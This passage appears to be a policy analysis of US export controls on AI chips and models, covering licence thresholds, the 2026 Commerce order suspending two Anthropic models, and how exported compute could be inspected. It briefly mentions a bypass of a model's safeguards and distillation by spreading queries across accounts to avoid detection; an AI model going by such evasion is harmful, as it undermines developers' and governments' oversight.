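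Counting each legal entity separately is the least plausible method. A Chinese company could get around it by setting up a subsidiary for every 750 chips, which is the sort of restructuring that BIS wants the customer checks to catch. And if both affiliates work on a model for their parent, all 800 chips arguably provide access "for" a single entity. The operator should therefore assume it needs a licence. If the two companies were unrelated, it would have a real case for not needing one, but it would be taking a risk.

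Splitting the chips between two sites changes the result only if the sites are not linked. With 400 H100s at each, neither site would exceed the threshold under any of the three methods.

A small data centre could also face a problem under an older control, which BIS says applies when a restricted-country company is the main remote user of a site, with more than half its compute. If the Thai data centre has 1,000 H100s, each affiliate uses 40 per cent of them and the two together use 80 per cent. The results of this test and the 12 million TPP test therefore both depend on whether customers should be added together, which is unclear. A single Chinese company renting 400 of a site's 700 H100s would be under 12 million TPP but would have more than half the site's compute.

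### The five-country licence requirement

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. A hospital in Jakarta that wants eight H100s for its own patients needs a licence, even if it has no Chinese customers. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

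BIS reviews these applications case by case. It considers US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. An honest Malaysian company could lose a sale because of its government's record. This gives the government a reason to improve its supervision, but it penalises the company for something it can't control. By contrast, A&O Shearman report a presumption of approval for the UAE and for the countries in groups D:1 and D:4, unless they are also restricted. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so on paper a Saudi buyer now has an easier path than a Singaporean one.

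Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement, though not from the 12 million TPP threshold, if the supplier files a monthly report on its shipments. The report must include:

- each party to the transaction, its role and its parent companies
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock code and export classification
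- its TPP and the number shipped
- the date of each transaction

Reports are due by the first business day of the next month. A supplier that ships servers to an American cloud company in Johor on Friday 29 January 2027 must report them by Monday 1 February.

These reports should give BIS a much better count of American-owned compute in the five countries than Malaysia has from its own permit records. But the required fields do not include serial numbers, which Gigabyte used to trace the rack in Shanghai. If BIS found one stolen GPU, it could see from the reports which companies had received that model, but it would need the manufacturer's records to identify the buyer. The reports describe shipments, so they do not show whether the chips are still at their destination a year later.

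### Can BIS regulate compute as a service?

BIS advised in January 2009 that the export rules did not cover the sale of computing power, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500. BIS took a similar view of companies that let foreigners use software on an American server without downloading it.

The Remote Access Rule does not formally reverse this advice. BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, which it clearly has power to control, and made the requirement depend on what the buyer will do with them. US export law has long contained such controls, for example on ordinary goods that the seller knows will go into a missile programme. This argument is strong for shipments made after the rule took effect.

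BIS's claim to authority is weaker when the chips are already abroad. When a data centre in Thailand signs a new customer, it sells a service but moves no hardware. BIS can reply that its regulations already define a transfer within a country as a change in end use or end user. But WilmerHale sees an apparent expansion of authority, because BIS would in effect be licensing a service that one foreign company sells to another.

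WilmerHale's best evidence is that BIS had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 statute to remote access through cloud services. BIS would hardly have needed the bill if it already had the power. But agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they think they have, so BIS's support is stronger evidence that it doubted its authority than that it lacked it. The bill has not become law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in January 2027.

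BIS's most contentious claim concerns the 2023 licence requirement for chips exported "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS now writes that this requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips. It says the words also cover chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that bought them or is the data centre's only or main remote user. In BIS's view, companies that read the rule differently should report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions contestable, and the National Law Review mocks them as a retroactive ban.

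BIS has a point about the wording, since "for" is broader than "to". Its other statements make the claim hard to accept:

- The AI Diffusion Rule mentioned cloud access expressly when it barred certain transfers, which suggests that BIS did not think a general phrase was enough.
- In May 2025 BIS warned cloud providers about training models for Chinese companies, but according to Mondaq it tied the licence requirement to weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.
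- In May 2026 BIS restated the 2023 requirement. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) summarises it in terms of where the company receiving the items has its headquarters, with no mention of remote users.

A cloud company that followed all this could have concluded in good faith that renting to Chinese customers was legal. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court said judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulation if that reading would unfairly surprise the people it regulates. BIS would probably struggle to win on this point against an operator that had relied on its published advice.

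The courts may not decide soon, because the 2018 statute exempts BIS's export decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging agency rules. A company might have to wait until BIS brings a case against it. WilmerHale also see a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all, because BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release.

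## Licensing access to models

A partner that wants AI for its ministries and companies does not always need chips of its own. An American developer can give the partner access to a finished model in three ways: by running the model in the United States and letting foreign users reach it over the internet, by running it in a data centre in the partner's country, or by handing over the weights so the partner can run it.

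| | Hosted in the United States | Hosted by the developer in the partner's country | Weights handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can see | Prompts, answers and usage, for as long as it keeps logs | The same, if the host state lets it send logs home | Only what the partner reports |
| What it can limit | Users, volume and subjects | The same, while its own staff control the servers | Whatever the contract forbids, if it learns of a breach |
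| What it can withdraw | All access, within hours | All access, but the host state may be able to keep a copy of the weights | Updates and support |
| What the partner must trust | The developer and the US government, to keep the service running and the data private | The same, though the data can stay in the country | That the model has no hidden faults |

Suppose a health ministry wants a model to summarise patient records. If the model runs in Virginia, the records leave the country and the developer may store them. If the developer runs it in the ministry's capital, the records can stay there, but the host state could gain access to the weights. If the ministry gets the weights, no outsider sees the records, but no outsider can take the weights back or stop the ministry from retraining the model to remove its safeguards.

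Of the three forms, only hosting in the United States avoids sending chips abroad. The other two need chips in the partner's country, although the developer or a cloud company can own them.

### The control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the US control list as entry 4E091. The entry covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The leading models of the time had used less than that, so BIS was aiming mainly at the next generation.

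According to Hogan Lovells, exporting such weights would have required a licence for every destination. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the top tier. Companies from the top tier could have received the weights within that tier under a licence exception if they stored them in a facility that met the rule's security standard.

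BIS did not control published weights, in line with its general policy on published software and technology. It also required no licence for a closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one. This was sensible, since a buyer who couldn't get the closed model could have downloaded something better. But it meant that any company, including a Chinese one, would have loosened the control on American closed models by releasing a strong open model.

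The entry also applied to weights that had never been in the United States. If a French company had trained a large enough closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips, it would have needed American permission to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. BIS also told cloud companies to watch for attempts to get around the control. If the US subsidiary of an Emirati company, for example, rented enough computing power to train such a model, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the subsidiary planned to take the model abroad.

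BIS never enforced this control or the rest of the rule, but the entry stayed in the regulations until the Remote Access Rule removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

### What the law still requires

Closed weights probably still count as "technology" under the export rules. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls them the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. But technology not on the control list normally needs a licence only for a few embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and dangerous end uses. Unless another entry on the list covers its model, an American developer can apparently send the weights to Abu Dhabi without a licence, even though the chips that run them may need one.

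The law is less settled on hosted access, where the weights stay on the developer's servers and the user receives only answers. BIS's older advice on software used over a network suggests that no licence is required. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives saw a need for new legislation when it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, though the bill is still pending.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public notice. A model that needs no licence one day may therefore need one the next. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

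### Claude Mythos in April 2026

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced a preview of a model called Mythos on 7 April 2026. Because Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic limited access to about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical infrastructure. Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 more, but White House officials told the company they opposed this, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*.

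The officials' main concern was security. Some also worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve about 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use. The report mentions no law or formal order behind the objection. Anthropic had chosen the first users itself, and the White House was relying on its influence over a company that was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

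The European Union was negotiating for access at the time, according to The Decoder's *The White House weighs whether Anthropic's Mythos is too valuable*. It had to deal with a private company, Anthropic, while the White House resisted the company's plans to add users, and it had no published criteria to meet. The short list of users did not guarantee security either, because by late April Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to the model.

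### The order of 12 June 2026

Two months later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued a legal order directing Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), hundreds of millions of people had access to the commercial model.

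The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of the company and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Kessler said the government had made its own assessment and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

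The legal authority for the order was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

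A deeper problem was whether using a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code. The government's best counterargument is that users can "distill" a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review questions this argument because the same rules do not treat giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though an engineer with enough time can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

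Rozenshtein suggests another theory, under which some individual answers, such as instructions for building cyberattack tools, could be controlled technology. This theory is stronger for dangerous answers but does little to justify cutting off a Danish accountant who wants help with a spreadsheet. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

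Commerce relaxed the order in stages. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the partners as major US firms and government agencies, whose foreign employees could also use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements again, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

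Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he withdrew the June controls completely a few days later. In return, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other things, according to the German broadcaster DW. A company had challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the withdrawal came too soon for developers to learn much about whether a similar order would survive a court challenge.

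The government has since pointed developers to a voluntary process. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part, so they have little real choice. Foreign governments will need the support of both a developer and US officials to get early access this way.

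### Can hosted access replace chip exports?

The June order is good evidence that a supplier can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic shut off two models worldwide within hours, whereas a US official could not have shut off GPUs in Abu Dhabi by sending a letter. Hosting also gives the supplier records of how customers use a model. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days to study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. A chip supplier normally has no comparable records of what its customers do.

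Withdrawing access, however, does not undo what a user has already gained. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied some of its models' abilities by systematically querying them. A laboratory can keep using the abilities it copied after its account is closed. Logs help only if someone notices the pattern of queries in time, and a careful user can make the pattern harder to notice by spreading the queries over many accounts.

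Partners will see the same power to withdraw access as the main reason not to depend on hosting. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities. British officials had even helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. CEPA, a Washington think tank focused on transatlantic relations, complains that the US government used a legal tool meant for adversaries to disable a model it had already reviewed.

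In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis argues that Europeans should not read the incident as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He is probably right about the motive, since the order cut off Americans too. But a hospital in Lyon that relied on the model would have lost access whatever the motive, and the French government had no say in when access returned.

The next withdrawal of model access could be more selective. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With reliable nationality checks, a developer could have kept its American customers during the June ban and cut off only foreigners. That would be fairer to the Americans but worse for foreign partners, because the damage in the United States gave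 Washington a strong reason to end the ban quickly.

Hosting the model in the partner's country would not have helped much, because the order covered foreign nationals everywhere. Anthropic would have had to stop serving them from a data centre in Paris as well. Local hosting does more for data protection, since it can keep patient records or tax files inside the country, though an American warrant could still reach them. The 30-day logs that reassure Washington can worry a foreign ministry, because they leave a month of its questions with an outside company.

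A partner can avoid both problems by downloading an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw and sends no logs to its developer. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. Their claim applies more easily to models than to chips, because a published file costs almost nothing to copy. But running the model still requires chips, so open models make hosted access easier for the partner to refuse and make chips more valuable.

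Hosting also does not reduce the number of chips needed. If Emirati users sent enough work to fill 35,000 GB300s in Abu Dhabi, the same work would need about as many in Texas, and American power to run them. The White House's worry in April about Anthropic's capacity suggests that foreign users would have to wait when capacity was short. A large programme of hosted access would need capacity reserved for foreign partners, and a developer's promise to reserve it would not bind BIS.

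For much work, such as writing software or translating documents, access to models hosted abroad is a reasonable substitute for importing chips, and it probably gives the partner a newer model than it could build. It cannot replace chips for a country that wants to train its own models, or for services that must continue through a dispute with Washington. Many partners could use American models hosted abroad for most purposes and keep enough chips at home to run an open model for hospitals, tax offices and emergency services if access ended. The size of that reserve would depend on how much work those services do, which officials can estimate more easily than international demand.

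## Why compute is harder to observe than weapons

The US government needs to know what happens to chips after they are exported. It already tracks exported weapons with embassy inspectors and a database of serial numbers, and much of that system would also work for chips. Inspectors could establish how many chips a partner has and where they are, but they would learn much less about who uses them and for what.

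### How the United States tracks exported arms

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme monitors weapons that the US government transfers to other governments. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme monitors weapons that American companies sell abroad under licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*.

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) runs Golden Sentry. DSCA's *Chapter 8, End Use Monitoring (EUM)* requires a government that receives weapons to use them only for the agreed purpose, keep them about as secure as the United States would, and let US officials inspect them. The government also needs written US consent before transferring them to anyone else or changing their use.

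Most weapons get only routine monitoring. US embassy officials watch for misuse while visiting bases for other reasons, and they must record at least one observation every quarter. Sensitive or easily stolen items get enhanced monitoring. National Law Review's *Golden Sentry Program Report FY2020* lists shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, night-vision devices and drones among the items the programme covered that year.

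For most items under enhanced monitoring, US inspectors must certify the storage site before delivery, and the military department handling the sale sends DSCA the serial numbers. Embassy officials then check the site's security and every serial number once a year. They also seal the containers, and they don't have to open a container if its seal is intact at the next visit, according to the U.S. Army's *End use monitoring is the key to success in foreign military sales*. The partner must report any missiles it fires.

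DSCA sends its own teams to check how well embassies and partners follow these rules. It gives about 60 days' formal notice and lists the items the team will look at. If intelligence suggests misuse, it can order a faster check on particular weapons.

A government that wants to pass weapons on must tell the State Department who will receive them and why, and give serial numbers for major equipment. The new recipient, usually through its foreign ministry, signs the same promises about use, security and further transfers.

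Blue Lantern checks can take place before a licence is granted, before shipment or after delivery. Officials verify that the buyer exists, ordered the goods and is using them as agreed. In the 2025 fiscal year the State Department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. Of the more than 350 cases it closed, 27 per cent had unfavourable results, down from more than a third the year before.

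That rate does not measure how often arms exports go wrong in general, because the department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to select exports for possible checks. The most common cause of an unfavourable result was refusal to cooperate, which accounted for 55 cases, more than half of the total. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the buyer existed. Most chips go to companies rather than armies, so Blue Lantern is a closer model than Golden Sentry in this respect. Chip inspectors should expect some operators to refuse to cooperate too.

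### What auditors found

Even weapons inventories are often incomplete. The Pentagon's inspector general found that in November 2024 the department had records for only 44 per cent of the items under enhanced monitoring in Israel, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza (Defense News, *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*, 2025). The Dayton Daily News describes the 44 per cent as a share of the items available for inspection, so coverage of all the items may have been lower. Investigators blamed the gaps on staff shortages and wartime conditions.

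In June 2023, inventories were overdue for about $1 billion worth of weapons in Ukraine, or 59 per cent by value of those under enhanced monitoring. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps delinquent tracking of over $1B in high tech weapons* (2024) adds that the process had improved since Russia's full-scale invasion. An overdue inventory means that nobody has confirmed in time that a weapon is still there, not that the weapon is missing.

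DSCA can let a partner in a war zone report its own inventories, for example with approved barcode scanners. During a war in the Gulf, BIS might have to let chip operators there report their own inventories too, at a time when they could most easily falsely report stolen chips as destroyed.

*U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined what happens after someone suspects a violation. It found that DSCA was tracking 158 incidents in February 2025. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 but could not show that it had decided whether most of the other incidents met the legal test for reporting. It had recorded no finding for 43 of the 105 closed cases.

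In one of these incidents, an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the missile's serial number, but the responsible official told GAO he had not investigated. GAO also selected 12 incidents for closer study and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the cases were under investigation. A chip registry would have the same weakness if nobody had the time or political backing to investigate suspicious entries.

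The Commerce Department, which would have to do this work for chips, also has staffing problems. In a separate report on firearms exports, GAO recommended that Commerce address personnel gaps and potentially conflicting duties in its end-use monitoring.

### A missile and a rack of chips

| Question | Missile | Rack of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by serial number | Yes, by serial number |
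| Can they locate it? | Yes, if they can reach the storage site | Yes, if they can enter the data centre |
| Is its use visible? | Often, because firing uses it up and leaves wreckage | Rarely, because the rack looks the same afterwards |
| Can someone elsewhere use it? | Only by persuading the holder to fire it | Yes, over a network |
| Can someone copy its product? | No, each missile works once | Yes, a trained model is a file |

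Counting chips would take more work than counting missiles, but it is feasible. The 35,000 GB300s that the Commerce Department approved for G42 would fill about 486 racks. If inspectors sealed the racks, one person could check all the seals in about 40 hours, at five minutes per rack. But a missile can sit untouched in its container for years, while technicians regularly open racks to replace failed parts. Each repair would break a seal, and an operator could claim that a missing chip had failed. A dishonest army could similarly claim to have fired a missile that it sold.

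Compute equipment is about as hard to find as weapons. A running rack needs so much power and cooling that it can't easily be moved to a new hiding place, but a single GPU board from the rack can be carried in a suitcase. DSCA puts some weapons under enhanced monitoring partly because they, too, are highly portable and easy to conceal.

Monitoring chips is similar to monitoring missiles until someone uses them. Launching a missile destroys it, often in front of witnesses, and inspectors will find an empty container at the next inventory. A training run can last a month without changing the chips, and the operator can delete the files afterward.

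Unlike a missile, a chip can be used by someone who doesn't possess it. A company in Shenzhen can use chips in Johor, and Chinese companies already rent chips abroad on a large scale. The retransfer rule for weapons applies when a government hands over title or possession. Renting out computing time transfers neither, so a rule copied word for word from an arms agreement would miss most of these rentals.

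The last row of the table, which compares how easily each can be copied, matters most over time. Copying a missile requires taking it apart and then building a factory, whereas anyone with a drive and access to the files can copy a trained model. Inspectors could therefore find every chip in place and every seal intact even though the model trained on those chips had already left the country.

### One server, two uses

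Suppose a hospital in a partner country owns a server with eight H100s. During the day, the server runs a model that detects tumours in scans. At night, an administrator lets a contractor for a restricted country's army log in and train a model that identifies vehicles in drone footage. The server has not moved, the hospital still owns it, and the chips' serial numbers match the export records.

If a hospital computer reads scans during the day and is still running at midnight, an inspector would have to examine its software and data to learn what it is doing. Even the software might not be enough, because the same kind of image-recognition program can learn to find tumours or tanks, depending on the images it trains on. The hospital could also have good reasons to train its own models overnight.

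Electricity use would not reveal such a server either, because it draws about 10 kilowatts at most, too little to stand out on a hospital's bill. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 126,000, roughly 1 per cent of the 12 million at which the Remote Access Rule requires a licence. The older controls on military end uses could still apply, but only if somebody knew about the contractor.

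Compute is harder to observe than weapons because chips are general-purpose. A missile is always a weapon, so inspectors only have to check who has it and whom they use it against. With chips, inspectors have to pick out a forbidden use from thousands of permitted ones that look the same from outside. The arms rules are also written for changes of purpose that are rare and physical. DSCA's examples include putting a weapon in a museum and converting equipment to commercial use, each of which needs US consent. A hospital's server can change purpose twice a day, and no licensing office could approve every change.

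The example also shows the limits of the problem. At 40 per cent utilisation, eight H100s perform about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations in a 12-hour night, which is more than enough for a specialised image model. But a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the old threshold for controlling model weights, would take the hospital's server about 2,000 years of nights. Training a frontier model in secret requires far more chips, and a cluster that large is much harder to hide.

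### Where the contrast is weaker

Arms inspectors also struggle to establish how weapons are used. Counting rifles in an armoury does not show whether soldiers have fired them at demonstrators. GAO found in 2022 that Golden Sentry's monitoring was not designed to detect whether partners used weapons for unauthorised purposes. GAO recommended that the Defense Department evaluate the problem, and two years later officials said they were still working with the State Department to set up a study.

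The government often learns about misuse by other routes. In 12 of the 158 incidents, US officials found out from the news or social media. In another case, an official noticed markings on American vehicles suggesting the partner had given them to an unauthorised unit. Weapons are used in the open, where strangers can photograph them. Computing leaves fewer such traces, though journalists have uncovered some of the largest chip rentals, including Oracle's cancelled lease with Tencent.

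Vague conditions make violations hard to establish for both weapons and compute. The State Department decided that one suspicious use of an American aircraft was not a violation because the sale agreement had not clearly defined the limits on its use. A chip licence that bans "military use" without saying whether this includes running an army's payroll could lead to the same result.

Large data centres are in some ways easier to watch than weapons. A 100-megawatt site needs a grid connection, cooling equipment and a large building, all of which outsiders can see. Because the chips in a training cluster work in step, a power company might even be able to infer from its readings that a very large training run was under way, but not who the customer was or what the model was for.

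Data centre owners also depend on their suppliers for spare parts, software updates and eventually newer chips, so the manufacturer has regular contact with the site and may notice odd orders. Buyers of fighter jets have a similar dependence, but a shoulder-fired missile can be stored for years without any contact with its manufacturer.

Compute has one big monitoring advantage over weapons, which is that somebody usually knows who the users are. A cloud operator has records of who pays, how many chips each customer rents and when. No Pentagon official gets a comparable daily record of what a foreign army does with its missiles. The operator may not know what its customers are training, and some data center landlords provide only space and power. Still, a company's billing system already contains much of what an inspector can't see from outside, so for rented compute the right to examine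 those records may be more useful than another annual count. Access to records would not have helped with the hospital, because its administrator had every reason to keep the contractor out of them.

### Should Congress review chip exports like arms sales?

Arms sales also differ from chip exports in how the US government approves them. Since 1976, the government has had to notify Congress before large arms sales, normally 30 days ahead, or 15 days for sales to NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block a sale by joint resolution, but the president can veto it. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions and that none has stopped a sale.

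Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thinks the more useful review happens earlier and in private. The State Department typically gives committees 20 to 40 days to ask questions before it sends the formal notice. If a senior committee member places a "hold" on the sale, the department generally waits until they have settled the matter, though it isn't legally required to. In February 2025 the Trump administration overrode a hold and sent the formal notice for $8 billion of sales to Israel.

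The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply the formal part of this process to AI chips. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress 30 days before licensing exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or other embargoed countries that the Secretary of State designated. The department would have to refuse licences for more powerful chips, including Nvidia's best Blackwell models, and the president could not waive the ban. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reports that this ban would last at least two years for China.

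The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. In March it still needed votes in the full House and Senate. By the end of April the Senate had its own version, according to *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

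Supporters want Congress to be able to stop sales that could help China's military and intelligence services. Khawam adds that formal notice brings a decision into public view and makes the president use political capital on a controversial sale, even when Congress has little chance of blocking it.

Some opponents see the bill as an attack on the president's authority, a view David Sacks endorsed while he was the White House AI adviser. This is a weak constitutional argument, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and the president's power to license exports comes from statutes. Congress has overruled the executive on technology exports before, when the defence act for 1999 moved commercial satellites from Commerce to State Department control.

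The policy objections are more serious. Sacks argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export bans to create a market for Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed the bill, which would add delay and uncertainty to some of the company's sales and prohibit others. Khawam doubts that the informal stage, which makes arms review work, would develop under an administration that rejects the idea of such a review. Without that stage, Congress would have a month to judge a complicated transaction. He also thinks a fixed ban could outlast the reasons for it.

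Congressional review before a sale would not make the chips easier to observe afterwards. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require "verifiable safeguards" that exported chips will not strengthen an adversary's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security found "significant verification challenges" with similar certificates in the January 2026 policy on chips for China, because buyers can redirect chips once they are in China. Members of Congress would be reviewing a promise about how the chips will be used, which neither they nor the Commerce Department could easily check.

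The AI OVERWATCH Act would not give Congress a say over chip exports to partners. Congressional review of arms sales mostly concerns friendly countries, because the United States does not sell missiles to adversaries such as China. The Act would instead have Congress review chip sales to adversaries. It would loosen the rules for other countries by exempting trusted American cloud companies from some licence requirements there, provided they kept ownership and control of the chips.

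Congress could extend the review to partners, and large orders would easily qualify. DSCA puts the threshold for notifying Congress of weapons retransfers to most countries outside NATO at $50 million, or $14 million for major equipment. The thresholds for original sales are similar. At the price of the servers Malaysia seized in October 2026, $50 million would buy roughly 1,000 chips, assuming eight per server, while G42's approval covered 35,000.

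Such a review could have shown legislators the amounts and conditions of the Gulf licences before the Commerce Department approved them. It would also have added 50 to 70 days to an already slow process if both the informal and formal stages had applied. But a review tied to licences would now miss G42, which has been able to buy advanced chips without a licence since July 2026. Congress would also have to review additions to the approved list to cover the largest exports to the UAE.

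## Methods of monitoring and what each can show

After an export, a government wants to know whether the chips are still where they were sent, whether they are running, who is using them, and for what. No single method can show all four.

### On-site inspections

BIS calls its inspections end-use checks. It uses pre-licence checks to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications to see whether the goods are there and being used properly. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), specialists pick risky shipments to verify from shipping, licensing and intelligence records, and an export control officer visits the buyer. BIS then rates the result as favourable, unfavourable or "unverified", meaning that the officer could not complete the check, for example because the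 buyer refused to cooperate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment, and officers stationed at US embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of them. The total covers every kind of dual-use product, so only some of the checks can have involved AI chips.

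BIS had only about a dozen of these officers in 2024. If that was still true in 2025, each averaged more than 130 checks that year. BIS has requested money for 40 more in fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq. GAO found that funded positions across all of BIS grew from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. The cost of a check is not public, but The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* gives the 2025 budget for all BIS export enforcement as $87 million. Dividing that by 1,840 checks gives about $47,000 per check, which is far too high because the same budget also pays for criminal investigations.

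The inspector general found that BIS had selected 642 of the 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 for a post-shipment check. Many of those exports were presumably harmless, so the low rate matters less than how BIS handled the checks it selected. The auditors found 99 of the checks still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. A similar delay over AI chips would give a smuggler time to place several more orders. The bureau's case system sends no reminders, so supervisors have to open each record to see whether it is overdue. In 13 cases, BIS had not put a buyer with an unsatisfactory result on its watch list. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

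*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out how inspectors should visit an AI data centre. The operator sends its licence, a list of serial numbers, a rack map and its delivery records in advance. Inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list, photograph them and report any gaps. They should also check that the machines work, because prosecutors in the Super Micro smuggling case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors about what was in the racks. The paper rates on-site inspection as highly effective but invasive and expensive, and recommends reserving it for risky exports and suspicious cases. All the paper's ratings are its two authors' judgements, not test results.

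Inspectors also see only the sites they know about. The paper cites Iraq in the 1980s, where international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. Similarly, an official could find all of G42's declared chips in order without discovering undeclared chips in a warehouse in another emirate.

Inspectors have cheaper alternatives to a visit. They can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee who carries a camera through the building. The paper rates both methods as moderately effective because an operator could stage or fake what the camera shows. BIS could also select chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a US embassy, where staff would check and return them. The paper rates this method as highly effective because the deadline would be hard to meet if the chips were in another country.

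The return requests would be more disruptive than the paper suggests. It argues that they would add little to the parts replacement that data centres already do, and cites a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would replace about 160 a year, while a thorough sample would require returning about 300. In a GB300 system, two GPUs share a module with a CPU, so the owner would have to remove at least two GPUs to return one.

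### How many chips to check

Suppose a site should hold 35,000 chips and 1 per cent of them, or 350, are missing. An inspector picks chips at random from the list of serial numbers and asks to see each one. The chance that any one of them is present is 0.99, so the chance that all of the first *n* are present is about 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, the inspector needs this to fall to 0.05:

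0.99ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298

About 300 checks are therefore enough, and at five minutes each they would take 25 hours. The number depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, so a site with 350,000 chips would also need about 300 checks if the same share were missing. Smaller thefts take many more checks to find. If only 35 of the 35,000 chips were missing, the inspector would need almost 2,900.

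Inspectors have to spread the sample over the whole site. Checking every chip in four racks would save time and cover 288 chips, nearly as many as the calculation requires. But if thieves had emptied five of the 486 racks, four racks chosen at random would include an empty one only about 4 per cent of the time.

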